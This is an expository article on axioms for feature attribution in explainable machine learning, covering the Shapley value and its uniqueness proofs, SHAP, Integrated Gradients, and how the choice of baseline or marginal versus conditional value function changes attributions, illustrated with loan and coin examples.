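# What axioms for explanation have achieved and failed to achieve in machine learning

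## What it means to define explanation by axioms

Explainable machine learning studies why trained models produce the outputs they do. A model here is a function f that turns an input x, such as the details of a loan application, into an output f(x), such as a credit score. Each detail in the input is called a feature. Nobody can tell why a large neural network produced an output by reading its formula, so researchers have devised methods that summarise the model's behaviour after training. One common summary is the feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the output. One way to choose among the many attribution methods is to write down axioms, which are formal properties that every explanation ought to have, and then prove which methods satisfy them.

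The choice matters because the methods disagree. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu et al., 2025) applied four methods to a neural network's prediction that a patient has diabetes. SHAP, a family of methods that uses a rule from game theory for dividing gains, counted the patient's body-mass index against the prediction. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change between a reference input and the actual one, counted it in favour.

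Practitioners often meet such conflicts. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had run into them. One recalled a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate study with 24 data scientists, 86% of responses showed that the respondent either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as going with a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes the disagreement mainly to differences in how methods handle interactions between features and correlated features. Even when two methods agree, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that neither is necessarily faithful to the model.

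### A loan with two features

Two interacting features are enough to produce the problem. Suppose a lender gives each applicant points for income and points for credit history, and the model's score is the lower of the two, f = min(income, credit history). An applicant with 1 point for income and 3 for credit history scores 1. To divide that score between the features, an attribution method needs a baseline to compare the applicant with, which can be a reference input or a distribution of inputs. If the baseline is an applicant with no points for either feature, who scores 0, the methods have a difference of 1 to divide.

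*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, includes this function with the same numbers, though not the loan example. Integrated Gradients moves both features together along a straight line from the baseline to the applicant. Income is the lower figure along the whole line, so it alone determines the score, and the method gives 1 to income and 0 to credit history. The Shapley value, the rule behind SHAP, moves the features one at a time and averages over the possible orders. The score stays at 0 until the second feature moves, so that feature gets credit for the whole gain. Each feature comes second in half the orders, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

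Both answers are arithmetically correct. Each set of numbers adds up to the applicant's score minus the baseline score, a property called completeness. Two people could agree on the model's output for every possible applicant and still disagree about how to divide that difference.

The baseline matters as much as the method. If the lender compares the applicant with someone who has the same income and no credit history, both methods give the whole point to credit history. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows the same reversal with a model that multiplies its two features, and concludes that both answers are valid, each for a different comparison.

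### What counts as an axiom

In this literature, an axiom is a formal property that every explanation a method produces must have, for all models and inputs in some class. A single counterexample therefore shows that a method fails the axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues give one for the practice of measuring a feature's importance by the model's gradient, its rate of change at the input. They require a feature to get a nonzero attribution if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. Their counterexample is a model with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient at the input is zero, so the feature gets no attribution even though it alone caused the output to rise.

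Many axioms start as desired properties, which are stated more loosely. For example, people who want to know how to reverse a decision presumably want advice that involves changing something. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) turns this idea into an axiom called Novelty, under which an explanation may not contain any feature value that the original input already has. The property is then precise enough for people to use it in a proof or object to it.

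An evaluation metric, by contrast, gives an explanation a score, which is a matter of degree and depends on the data. A typical metric perturbs the features that the explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's output moves on average. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) cite a review that found more than 400 such metrics, and they take this as a sign that the field has no consensus on what to measure.

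Instead of using axioms to restrict what an attribution may be, one can define it directly. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) do this in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* because they find the usual axioms too restrictive. They define attributions for simple models that output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then add these models together to build more complicated ones. They keep only the linearity axiom (the attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions), because they need it to extend the definition to the complicated models. Different starting definitions lead to different existing methods, so the choice of definition has to settle which method to use, as the axioms were supposed to do.

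Modelling assumptions determine which question an explanation answers before any axiom is applied. One such assumption is the baseline, and another is the value function, the rule that assigns a value to a model's output when only some features are known. Completeness holds for the loan applicant under both baselines above, so it gives no reason to choose between them. Sarpong and Commey list five such choices and hold that no attribution method avoids them.

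### Where the method comes from

Machine learning researchers borrowed this approach from economics and voting theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how much taking part in a game is worth to a player when groups of players can earn more together than apart. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes his answer as an evaluation of the player's prospects before the game begins. Shapley derived it from axioms that exactly one formula satisfies (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). SHAP treats features as the players and the model's output as the earnings.

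Kenneth Arrow had applied axioms to voting two years earlier. He considered every procedure for turning individual rankings of candidates into a collective ranking, and asked which meet five plausible conditions. He proved that none does when there are three or more candidates and at least two voters. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a consistent ranking. If a third of the voters rank x over y over z, a third y over z over x, and a third z over x over y, then two-thirds prefer x to y, two-thirds prefer y to z, and two-thirds prefer z to x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow's method has become more influential than the theorem.

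The same entry separates two ways of defending a voting rule. A procedural defence shows that the rule treats voters and options properly. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that handles every pattern of votes, treats voters alike, treats options alike and responds positively to changes of vote. An epistemic defence assumes an independent fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and shows that the rule tends to find it. Axioms for attribution are mostly procedural, but people who consult an explanation usually want to find something out.

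### Uniqueness, impossibility and triviality

May's result is a uniqueness theorem, a proof that exactly one method satisfies a list of axioms. Some theorems rule out many methods but leave more than one. For example, Amgoud and Cooper use nine axioms for counterfactual explanations, which describe how a decision could have been different, and their theorems identify five families of methods.

An impossibility theorem, like Arrow's, proves that no method can meet a given list of requirements. Amgoud and Cooper prove one for four requirements: every applicant gets an explanation, no explanation is empty, applicants with the same decision get the same explanations, and an explanation contains only feature values the applicant lacks (Novelty). Suppose the rejected applicants between them have every possible value of every feature. Any explanation they share can contain only values that all of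 them lack, and there are none, so it must be empty.

Other impossibility theorems concern whether methods that satisfy certain axioms can perform a particular task. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for reasonably rich classes of models, complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at questions like whether raising a feature would raise the output.

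Triviality results show that a requirement excludes too little. One popular axiom requires that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the explanation, but a method that returns the same numbers for every input satisfies it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) compares explainers on four stability axioms and finds that randomly generated explanations meet one of them, robustness to shifts in the data, even though they are meaningless. Causal abstraction, a definition of when a simple algorithm explains a network's inner workings, raises the same concern.

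### The argument from axioms

The argument for choosing an explanation method by axioms has three premises: there is no ground truth to check explanations against, each axiom is compelling, and only one method satisfies them all. The conclusion is that people should use that method. The best-known version is in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which states three "desirable properties", proves that only one solution has all three, and on that basis proposes SHAP as a unified measure of feature importance.

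Sundararajan and colleagues adopted the premise about ground truth after their attempts to test explanations failed. A common test alters the pixels that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's score drops. But the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They found no empirical test that could distinguish between a bad explanation, a badly behaved model and a side effect of the alteration.

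Miró-Nicolau and colleagues dispute the premise. They generate artificial data from which they can remove a component cleanly, and they take the resulting change in the model's output as the component's true importance. This avoids the unnatural inputs but assumes a definition of importance. In the loan example, setting either feature to zero takes the score from 1 to 0, so each feature would have a true importance of 1. These add up to 2, which no complete attribution can match, so someone who accepts completeness would reject them as the true values. The premise therefore seems right about shares of credit, but it is wrong about many of the questions people bring to an explanation. For example, whether this applicant would score higher with more income is a fact about the model, and anyone with access can find it by running the model again.

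The premise that each axiom is compelling rests on persuasion, which is a respectable basis. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018) argue in *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?* that people who would balk at a whole theory may readily accept simple conditions that are equivalent to it. The equivalence also works in reverse, because a reader who dislikes what the axioms imply has a reason to drop one. Arrow's critics did this, and so do Taimeskhanov and Garreau, after proving how much follows from three familiar axioms: completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, which assigns zero to any feature that never affects the output. For smooth models, any method that satisfies all three gives each feature the gradient times its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also responds smoothly to changes in the model, the remainder is small whenever the model is close to linear.

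SHAP and Integrated Gradients each have a uniqueness theorem, but they give different answers in the loan example. The theorems do not contradict each other because each covers a restricted class of methods. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that add up one number for each feature present, with the meaning of "absent" already fixed. Sundararajan and colleagues consider methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, and they acknowledge that averaging over several paths allows other methods, including the Shapley value.

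Even if we grant all the premises, the conclusion still requires showing that the only method with certain properties is also fit for what people use it for. Sarpong and Commey claim less for axioms. In their view, the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, and axioms serve to convert "an unresolvable empirical dispute into a modeling decision".

### Three questions to ask of an axiom system

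A uniqueness theorem rules out rival methods only within the class of methods it covers and under the assumptions it holds fixed. Completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom and symmetry (equal credit for features that play interchangeable roles) rule out neither answer to the loan example.

A proof can end a disagreement between people who accept its axioms. If one side rejects an axiom, as Taimeskhanov and Garreau reject completeness, the disagreement shifts from the methods to the axioms. That may still be progress if the axioms are easier to argue about.

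An explanation can satisfy the axioms and still lead users to false conclusions about the model. For example, two complete explanations of the loan applicant's score could each mislead the applicant. If told that credit history earned half the score, the applicant might try to improve it, but the score would stay at 1 however good the credit history became, because income limits the score. If told that credit history contributed nothing, the applicant might neglect it, and the score would fall once credit history dropped below 1 point.

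## The Shapley axioms and the proof that one rule satisfies them

A cooperative game consists of a set of players, N, and a function v that gives a number to every group of players, or coalition. The number v(S) is what the members of coalition S can earn together without the others. The empty coalition earns nothing, so v(∅) = 0. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, explains that this version of the theory assumes players can transfer something like money to each other without loss. Shapley wanted a fair rule that gives a single division of the full group's earnings in every game.

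Suppose player 1 can earn 10 alone, player 2 can earn 20 alone, and together they earn 50. If each keeps what they could have earned alone, 20 remains that neither could have earned without the other. Shapley's axioms settle who gets it. Writing φᵢ(v) for the payment to player i in the game v, they are:

- Completeness: the payments add up to what the full group earns, so Σφᵢ(v) = v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v).
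- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v) = 0.
- Linearity: if every coalition's earnings in one game are the sum of its earnings in two others, the payments are sums too. In symbols, φᵢ(v + w) = φᵢ(v) + φᵢ(w).

Shapley's own list, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reproduces, has three axioms because he combined completeness and the dummy axiom into one. The combined axiom requires the members of a coalition T to receive exactly v(T) between them if the players outside T never make any difference.

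The rule that satisfies these axioms is the Shapley value, which averages what each player adds over all orders of joining. If player 1 arrives first, player 1 adds 10 and player 2 adds 40. If player 2 arrives first, player 2 adds 20 and player 1 adds 30. The averages are 20 for player 1 and 30 for player 2. For n players the formula is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [(|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n!] × [v(S) − v(S∖{i})],

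where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is player i's marginal contribution, the amount that i adds to the others in S. The first bracket is the share of the n! orders in which i arrives just as S becomes complete: the other members of S can come before i in any order, and everyone else can come afterwards in any order.

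### Why no other rule will do

The formula satisfies the axioms. In any order of arrival, the players' contributions sum to v(N), and a dummy contributes nothing. The formula gives every order the same weight, so it treats interchangeable players alike. A player's contribution in v + w is the sum of its contributions in v and in w.

Proving that no other rule satisfies the axioms takes three steps. The first step, which uses no axioms, breaks the game into simple pieces called unanimity games. Each unanimity game pays a fixed amount to any coalition that includes all the members of some group T, and nothing to any other coalition. Every game is a sum of unanimity games, and there is only one way to choose the amounts. Starting with the smallest groups, one assigns each group its earnings minus the total already assigned to the smaller groups inside it. In the example, the amounts are 10 for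 player 1 alone, 20 for player 2 alone, and the remaining 20 for the pair.

The second step finds the payments in each piece. Suppose a unanimity game pays c for the group T. Players outside T add nothing, so the dummy axiom gives them zero. Players inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal payments, and completeness makes those payments sum to c. Each member of T therefore gets c divided by the size of T.

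The third step uses linearity to add the pieces back together. Player 1 gets 10 from the first piece, nothing from the second and half of 20 from the third, which makes 20. Player 2 gets 0 + 20 + 10 = 30. Since the axioms determined each share, any rule that satisfies all four must agree with Shapley's formula.

Symmetry and the dummy axiom affect the answer only because linearity carries over what they imply about the simpler games. Neither applies directly to the original game, which has no dummy and whose two players are not interchangeable. Completeness does apply directly, but it allows any split of the 50.

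Each axiom is necessary, because if we drop any one, other rules also satisfy the rest. The table below adds a third player who contributes nothing and gives one such rule for each axiom.

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Completeness | Pay each player what the full group would lose without them | 30 | 40 | 0 |
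| Symmetry | Pay each player what they add when all join in the order 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Dummy | Divide the total equally among all players | 16⅔ | 16⅔ | 16⅔ |
| Linearity | Divide the total equally among all players who are not dummies | 25 | 25 | 0 |

Some of these alternatives can be used to explain models. Removing one feature at a time and recording the change in output satisfies every axiom except completeness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a proposal to relax symmetry. If one feature is known to cause another, the method averages only over orders in which the cause comes first, so a feature that merely repeats its cause gets no credit.

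### Young's proof without linearity

In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, H. Peyton Young (1982) replaced both linearity and the dummy axiom with a condition called strong monotonicity. If a game changes so that a player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, the player's payment must not fall. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies this condition, completeness and symmetry. The published version, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (Young, 1985), recommends the value for problems in which the game itself changes over time, such as sharing the costs of a joint project.

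The proof uses a consequence of monotonicity. If a player's marginal contributions are the same in two games, the player's payment must also be the same, because it may not fall in moving from either game to the other. In the example, player 1 contributes 10 alone and 30 on top of player 2. Removing the piece worth 20 that player 2 earns alone leaves a smaller game with a total of 30 to divide. Player 1's contributions do not change, so player 1's payment does not change either. In the smaller game, player 2 contributes nothing alone and 20 on top of player 1, exactly as in a game where the pair earns 20 together and neither earns anything alone. Symmetry and completeness give each player 10 in that game, so player 2 also gets 10 in the smaller game, which leaves 20 for player 1. Player 1 must therefore get 20 in the original game too, which leaves 30 for player 2. Young's general proof repeats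 this kind of step for games with more pieces.

Serrano calls the two theorems "dual". Shapley assumed linearity and derived payment by marginal contributions, while Young assumed that payments depend on marginal contributions and derived linearity.

### From players to features

Lundberg and Lee built their theorem about models on Young's version. They treat an explanation as a small model in its own right. It has one switch per feature, zᵢ, which is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and its output is

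g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M,

where M is the number of features. The number φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, and φ₀ is the output when every feature is absent. To compare g with the real model, one needs a rule that turns a pattern of switches into an input the model can process. For an image, for example, the rule might replace the absent parts with the average colour of the surrounding pixels. The model's output then plays the role of v(S), once φ₀ has been subtracted so that the empty coalition is worth zero. The theorem takes this choice of value function as given.

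Lundberg and Lee impose three properties. Local accuracy is completeness, which requires φ₀ and the attributions of the features present to sum to f(x). Missingness gives zero to any feature that is absent from the input being explained. It differs from the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that is present but makes no difference. Consistency is Young's monotonicity applied to features. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution must not fall.

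Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produced explanations of this additive form. Three used Shapley's formula. Of the others, LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on altered versions of the input, while DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through a neural network, layer by layer. All six satisfied missingness, and the theorem allows only one method with all three properties, so Lundberg and Lee concluded that any method in the class that does not yield Shapley values must violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

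Lundberg and Lee's theorem is false as stated, but adding symmetry as an axiom repairs it. Young's proof needs symmetry, which they left out because they believed that consistency implied it. Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025), gives a counterexample in which a rule removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output. The drops add up to the total, so the rule satisfies local accuracy. Each attribution is one of the feature's own marginal contributions, so the rule is also consistent. But if a model outputs 3 with both of its features, 1 with either alone and 0 with neither, the rule gives 2 to the feature it removes first and 1 to the other, which violates symmetry because the features are interchangeable.

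The gap affects the loan example, in which the score is the lower of two figures. A rule that always removes income first gives the full point to income and nothing to credit history. This rule has all three published properties, so they cannot rule out its answer in favour of an equal split.

Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that adds symmetry, but only between features that are present in the input. Without that restriction, a present feature could be interchangeable with a missing one. Missingness would give zero to the missing feature, symmetry would then give zero to the present one, and the attributions could no longer add up to the output. The thesis also corrects the weights in the original formula, which count missing features. In one of its examples, the output rises from 0 to 2, but the attributions from the original formula sum to 1. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*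 (2025) repeats the uncorrected theorem, without symmetry, eight years after it first appeared.

### What the theorem made possible

Putting the methods in one form let researchers prove how they are related. For example, Lundberg and Lee described layer-wise relevance propagation as DeepLIFT with a particular reference point, and LIME as a regression that would return Shapley values if it used different weights. Sarpong and Commey count such results among the main reasons to study axioms, because no one could learn from comparing two pictures of highlighted pixels that the methods that produced them compute the same quantity.

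The formula also gave approximation algorithms a definite target. Computing Shapley values exactly requires the model's output for every coalition of features, and 30 features have more than a billion coalitions. Lundberg and Lee's answer was Kernel SHAP, which fits the additive explanation g to the outputs for a sample of coalitions. The fit minimises the squared errors, with a weight for each coalition. LIME's designers had chosen their weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the full regression return Shapley values. For a coalition of s features out of M, the weight is

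(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)],

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, which forces the explanation to match the model exactly in those two cases.

In the two-player game, for example, both single-player coalitions have the same weight, so the regression finds the two numbers that sum to 50 and lie as close as possible to 10 and 20. It raises each by 10, giving 20 and 30.

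Because the exact values exist, researchers can measure how far an approximation is from them. Lundberg and Lee did this for two decision trees, one using all ten of its features and one using only 3 of 100. Kernel SHAP gave more accurate estimates than the earlier sampling method from the same number of model runs. LIME's numbers could differ significantly from the Shapley values.

Researchers also used the properties to find faults in methods already in use. The Saabas method explains a tree model's prediction by following the input down the tree and crediting the feature at each branch with the change in the average output. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) reports that this method, the only earlier one for explaining individual predictions of tree models, has local accuracy and missingness but not consistency.

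For example, suppose a model gives 4 points to applicants who have both a job and a home, and nothing to anyone else, and that all four combinations are equally common. The average score is 1. If the tree checks for a job first, learning that an applicant has a job raises the average to 2, so the job gets 1 point of credit. Learning that the applicant also has a home raises it to 4, so the home gets 2. Now suppose the lender adds a point for owning a home, and the new tree checks for a home first. The average is now 1.5, and learning that the applicant has a home raises it to 3. A home adds more to the score than before, but its credit has fallen from 2 to 1.5. Its Shapley value, calculated from the same kind of averages, rises from 1.5 to 2.

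Anyone who wants to compare attributions before and after a model is retrained has reason to care about this fault, whatever they think of the other axioms. The theory established that the method had a defect its users could recognise as one, and that a replacement without it was available.

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people share the intuitions behind the axioms. In one task, participants divided the winnings of three men who together earned $1 for each question their top scorer got right. The men got 5, 4 and 0 right, so they earned $5, which the Shapley value divides into $3, $2 and $0. In the other task, participants divided a sickness score between two symptoms. Their answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This suggests that people find the Shapley value a natural way to share credit. But participants were told to divide a total in both tasks, so the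 results could not show whether such shares help anyone understand a model.

### The objection to linearity

Linearity is reasonable when dividing money. If the same partners run two businesses, each partner's share should not depend on whether they settle the accounts separately or together. It is less clear why someone who wants to understand one model should care how its explanation relates to that of a sum of models. Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has little meaning in itself, and they quote a game theory textbook in which Osborne and Rubinstein call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Serrano also considers it the axiom with the least normative content, included mainly to simplify the calculation.

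A rival rule for two players shows what linearity excludes. Each player keeps what they can earn alone, and the rest is divided in proportion to the size of those amounts (equally, if both are zero). In the original game, player 1 gets 16⅔ and player 2 gets 33⅓. The rule satisfies completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but it fails linearity, which requires the players to divide the joint 20 in the same way however much each can earn alone. For an explanation, it is not obvious that a joint effect should be divided equally when one feature matters far more than the other by itself.

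Kumar and colleagues concede that linearity suits additive models. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its value's difference from its average, which is what most people would expect. If we drop the linearity axiom and divide the total equally among the non-dummy features, every feature that differs from its average gets the same number, however large or small its coefficient. But this shows only that equal division is a bad rule. The proportional rule also gives each feature its own term, because an additive model has no joint effect to divide.

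Ensembles provide a better defence of linearity. A random forest, for example, outputs the average of many decision trees, so sums of models occur in practice and not only in proofs. Linearity guarantees that the attributions for the forest are the averages of those for its trees, so a program can compute them tree by tree.

Kumar and colleagues argue against linearity with a model that multiplies its features together, where the features are independent and average zero. The expected output is zero unless every feature is known, so the Shapley value divides the output equally among the features, even if one is much larger than the rest. They regard this as uninformative for anyone who wants to know which change to the input would move the output most. The example is a fair criticism of Shapley values but not of linearity. All the features are interchangeable in this game, so completeness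 and symmetry force the equal split on their own.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms do not need to hold for all games at once. To fix the answer for one game, it is enough to apply them to games built by adding and subtracting its subgames, in which only some of the players take part. For a model, the subgames are versions of the same prediction in which some features stay absent throughout. Defending linearity therefore does not require comparing unrelated models, though the argument still needs sums of games.

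Young's theorem derives linearity from completeness, symmetry and consistency, so a critic of linearity has to reject one of those three. The proportional rule fails consistency. Suppose player 2 earns 5 alone instead of 20, and the pair earns 35 instead of 50. Player 1 still contributes 10 alone and 30 when added to player 2, but the proportional rule raises player 1's payment from 16⅔ to 23⅓. A business partner could fairly object to being paid differently for the same contribution. That objection does not apply to features, and a user might want a feature's attribution to depend on how much the other features matter. Serrano notes that paying by marginal contribution has a long tradition in economics, but that tradition concerns what people should be paid. Lundberg and Lee's theorem needs a separate argument that only a feature's marginal contributions help someone understand its role.

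## How the meaning of a missing feature changes the Shapley answer

Shapley's theorem takes the value function as given, but a trained model does not come with one. To compute the model's output from an applicant's income alone, someone must first decide how to handle the missing credit history. Researchers have proposed several rules for this, and Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* that the resulting attributions differ so much that they make the uniqueness result "meaningless".

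### Three ways to leave a feature out

Let x be the input to explain, S the set of features that are present, R the set of features that are absent, and X an input drawn at random from the data. Most methods use one of three value functions:

- The baseline version takes the absent features from a single reference input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).
- The marginal version takes them from randomly drawn inputs and averages the outputs, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)].
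- The conditional version averages the model's output over only those inputs that share the known values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

To value an applicant's income alone, the marginal version combines that income with the credit histories of randomly chosen applicants, including people who earn far more or far less, and averages the model's outputs. The conditional version averages only over the credit histories of applicants with the same income. The two averages are equal if income and credit history are independent, but otherwise they generally differ. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" and the conditional version "observational".

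Even the marginal average has two variants. An analyst can draw all the absent features from the same person, which preserves the relations among them, or draw each from a different person. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that multiplies two features, which are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. The average output is 0.5 with joint draws and 0.25 with separate draws. When both features are 1, the attributions therefore add up to 0.5 with joint draws and 0.75 with separate draws.

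### Two identical coins

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with an example that amounts to two coins that always land the same way, heads (1) half the time and tails (0) the other half. The model outputs the first coin and ignores the second, so f = x₁. Suppose both show heads. The output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so each method divides the remaining 0.5 between the two coins.

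| Coins known | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when the second coin alone is known. The marginal version keeps the second coin at heads and treats the first as equally likely to show heads or tails. The conditional version considers only the cases in which the second coin shows heads, and in all of them the first does too.

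Under the marginal version, the first coin adds 0.5 whether it joins first or last, and the second adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional version, whichever coin joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

Both answers satisfy all four of Shapley's axioms. In the marginal game, the second coin never changes the value, so the dummy axiom gives it zero credit. In the conditional game, neither coin is a dummy and the two are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness force an equal split. Accepting the axioms means accepting both answers, each for its own game, even though the conditional answer gives half the credit to a coin the model never uses.

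Janzing and colleagues trace the puzzle to a confusion between two functions. The axioms apply to v, but people who want an explanation care about f. Knowing the second coin's result changes v but not f. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore restate the axioms as properties of the model. Their dummy axiom requires zero attribution for any feature that f does not use, and the conditional version violates it on real data as well. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features. The model used only three, but the conditional version gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

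The conditional version can also mislead users about a feature the model does use. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y, and the data contain three equally common inputs: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the conditional attribution for y falls from about 16 to about −8. This happens because x is always 1 when y is 0 in these data, so a low y predicts a high output. A user who compared the two explanations might conclude that raising y lowers the output.

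Some of the other failures on their list are less convincing. They report that the conditional version violates linearity, using the models y² and x and an input where both features are 5. But they count only y as a player in the first model, only x in the second, and both in the sum. If both features are players throughout, y gets 11.25 in the first model, 2 in the second and 13.25 in the sum, as linearity requires. They also object that when a model adds two independent features and both equal 2, the features can get unequal credit because one takes that value more often. Janzing and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the attributions explain a departure from the average, and a value further from its feature's average contributes more to that departure.

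### True to the model

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call marginal attributions true to the model and conditional ones true to the data. They argue that the choice between them depends on the application.

The main argument for the marginal version comes from the theory of causation. Judea Pearl distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Observing heads on the second coin reveals what the first one shows, but typing "heads" into the program's second field doesn't change its first field. Janzing and colleagues argue that explaining an algorithm means setting its inputs, because the inputs cause the output however the features are causally related in the outside world. The expected output after setting some inputs and leaving the others alone is the marginal average.

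This argument is stronger than the experiments that accompany it. Janzing and colleagues compared both versions with what they took to be the true attributions for linear models, which multiply each coefficient by the feature's value minus its average. The marginal version came much closer on both simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements. But for a linear model, that formula is the marginal Shapley value, so the marginal version was certain to come closer.

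A test by Chen and colleagues has a similar limitation. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. But in a logistic regression the log odds are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly its marginal Shapley value. The experiment illustrates that marginal values are good for finding the features that move this model's output, but it is not independent evidence in their favor.

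A drawback of the marginal version is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur, such as one head and one tail in the coin example. A second model that outputs the second coin and ignores the first would agree with the original on every input that can occur, but the marginal attributions are 0.5 and 0 for the original and 0 and 0.5 for the second model. The conditional version gives 0.25 and 0.25 for both. Whether the explanations should differ depends on whether they are meant to describe the program or its behaviour in use.

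The problem is worse with a neural network, because training does little to determine how the network behaves on unrealistic inputs. In *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) built a network that predicted income from census data and made it depend on the person's sex. They then retrained it to reverse that dependence, but only on unrealistic inputs. The retrained network made the same prediction as before for more than 99% of the people in the test data, but the average attribution for sex became negative under the baseline and marginal versions. A company could use the same trick to hide discrimination from an auditor. Conditional attributions gave only partial protection, because the average attribution for sex still fell by more than half.

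### True to the data

People often train a model to learn about the world, in which case the particular model matters less. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, a kind of linear regression that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. If it drops a gene that the response depends on, the marginal version gives that gene no credit. The conditional version spreads credit across the group, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

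Conditional attributions spread credit across correlated features. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at an input where every feature is 1 and every average is 0. The marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3. For normally distributed features, the conditional attributions for x₂ and x₃ both approach 2.5 as the correlation between them approaches 1.

When Chen and colleagues replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, marginal attributions also recovered more of the true genes than they had with Lasso. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation for the Lasso model took six hours. A scientist who wants credit to reflect correlations can therefore choose a model that shares weight this way and still use an explanation that is true to the model.

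The two sides also disagree about whether giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use helps or hinders checks for fairness. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model did not include body-mass index, but the conditional version gave it credit because it is correlated with the other features. They consider this useful for detecting bias, since a model may rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that was left out. Sundararajan and Najmi consider it dangerous, because an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses the feature. Each side is right about the question it is asking, but an auditor cannot tell from the conditional attribution whether the model uses the feature itself or a stand-in, as the identical attributions for the two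 coin models show.

Conditional attributions also depend on which features the analyst lists, even when the model stays the same. If the analyst leaves out the second coin, the first coin's credit rises from 0.25 to 0.5. If the analyst instead adds a third identical coin to the original two, each gets one-sixth. Kumar and colleagues, who call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22", point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures, depending on whether they include a feature that duplicates a sensitive one.

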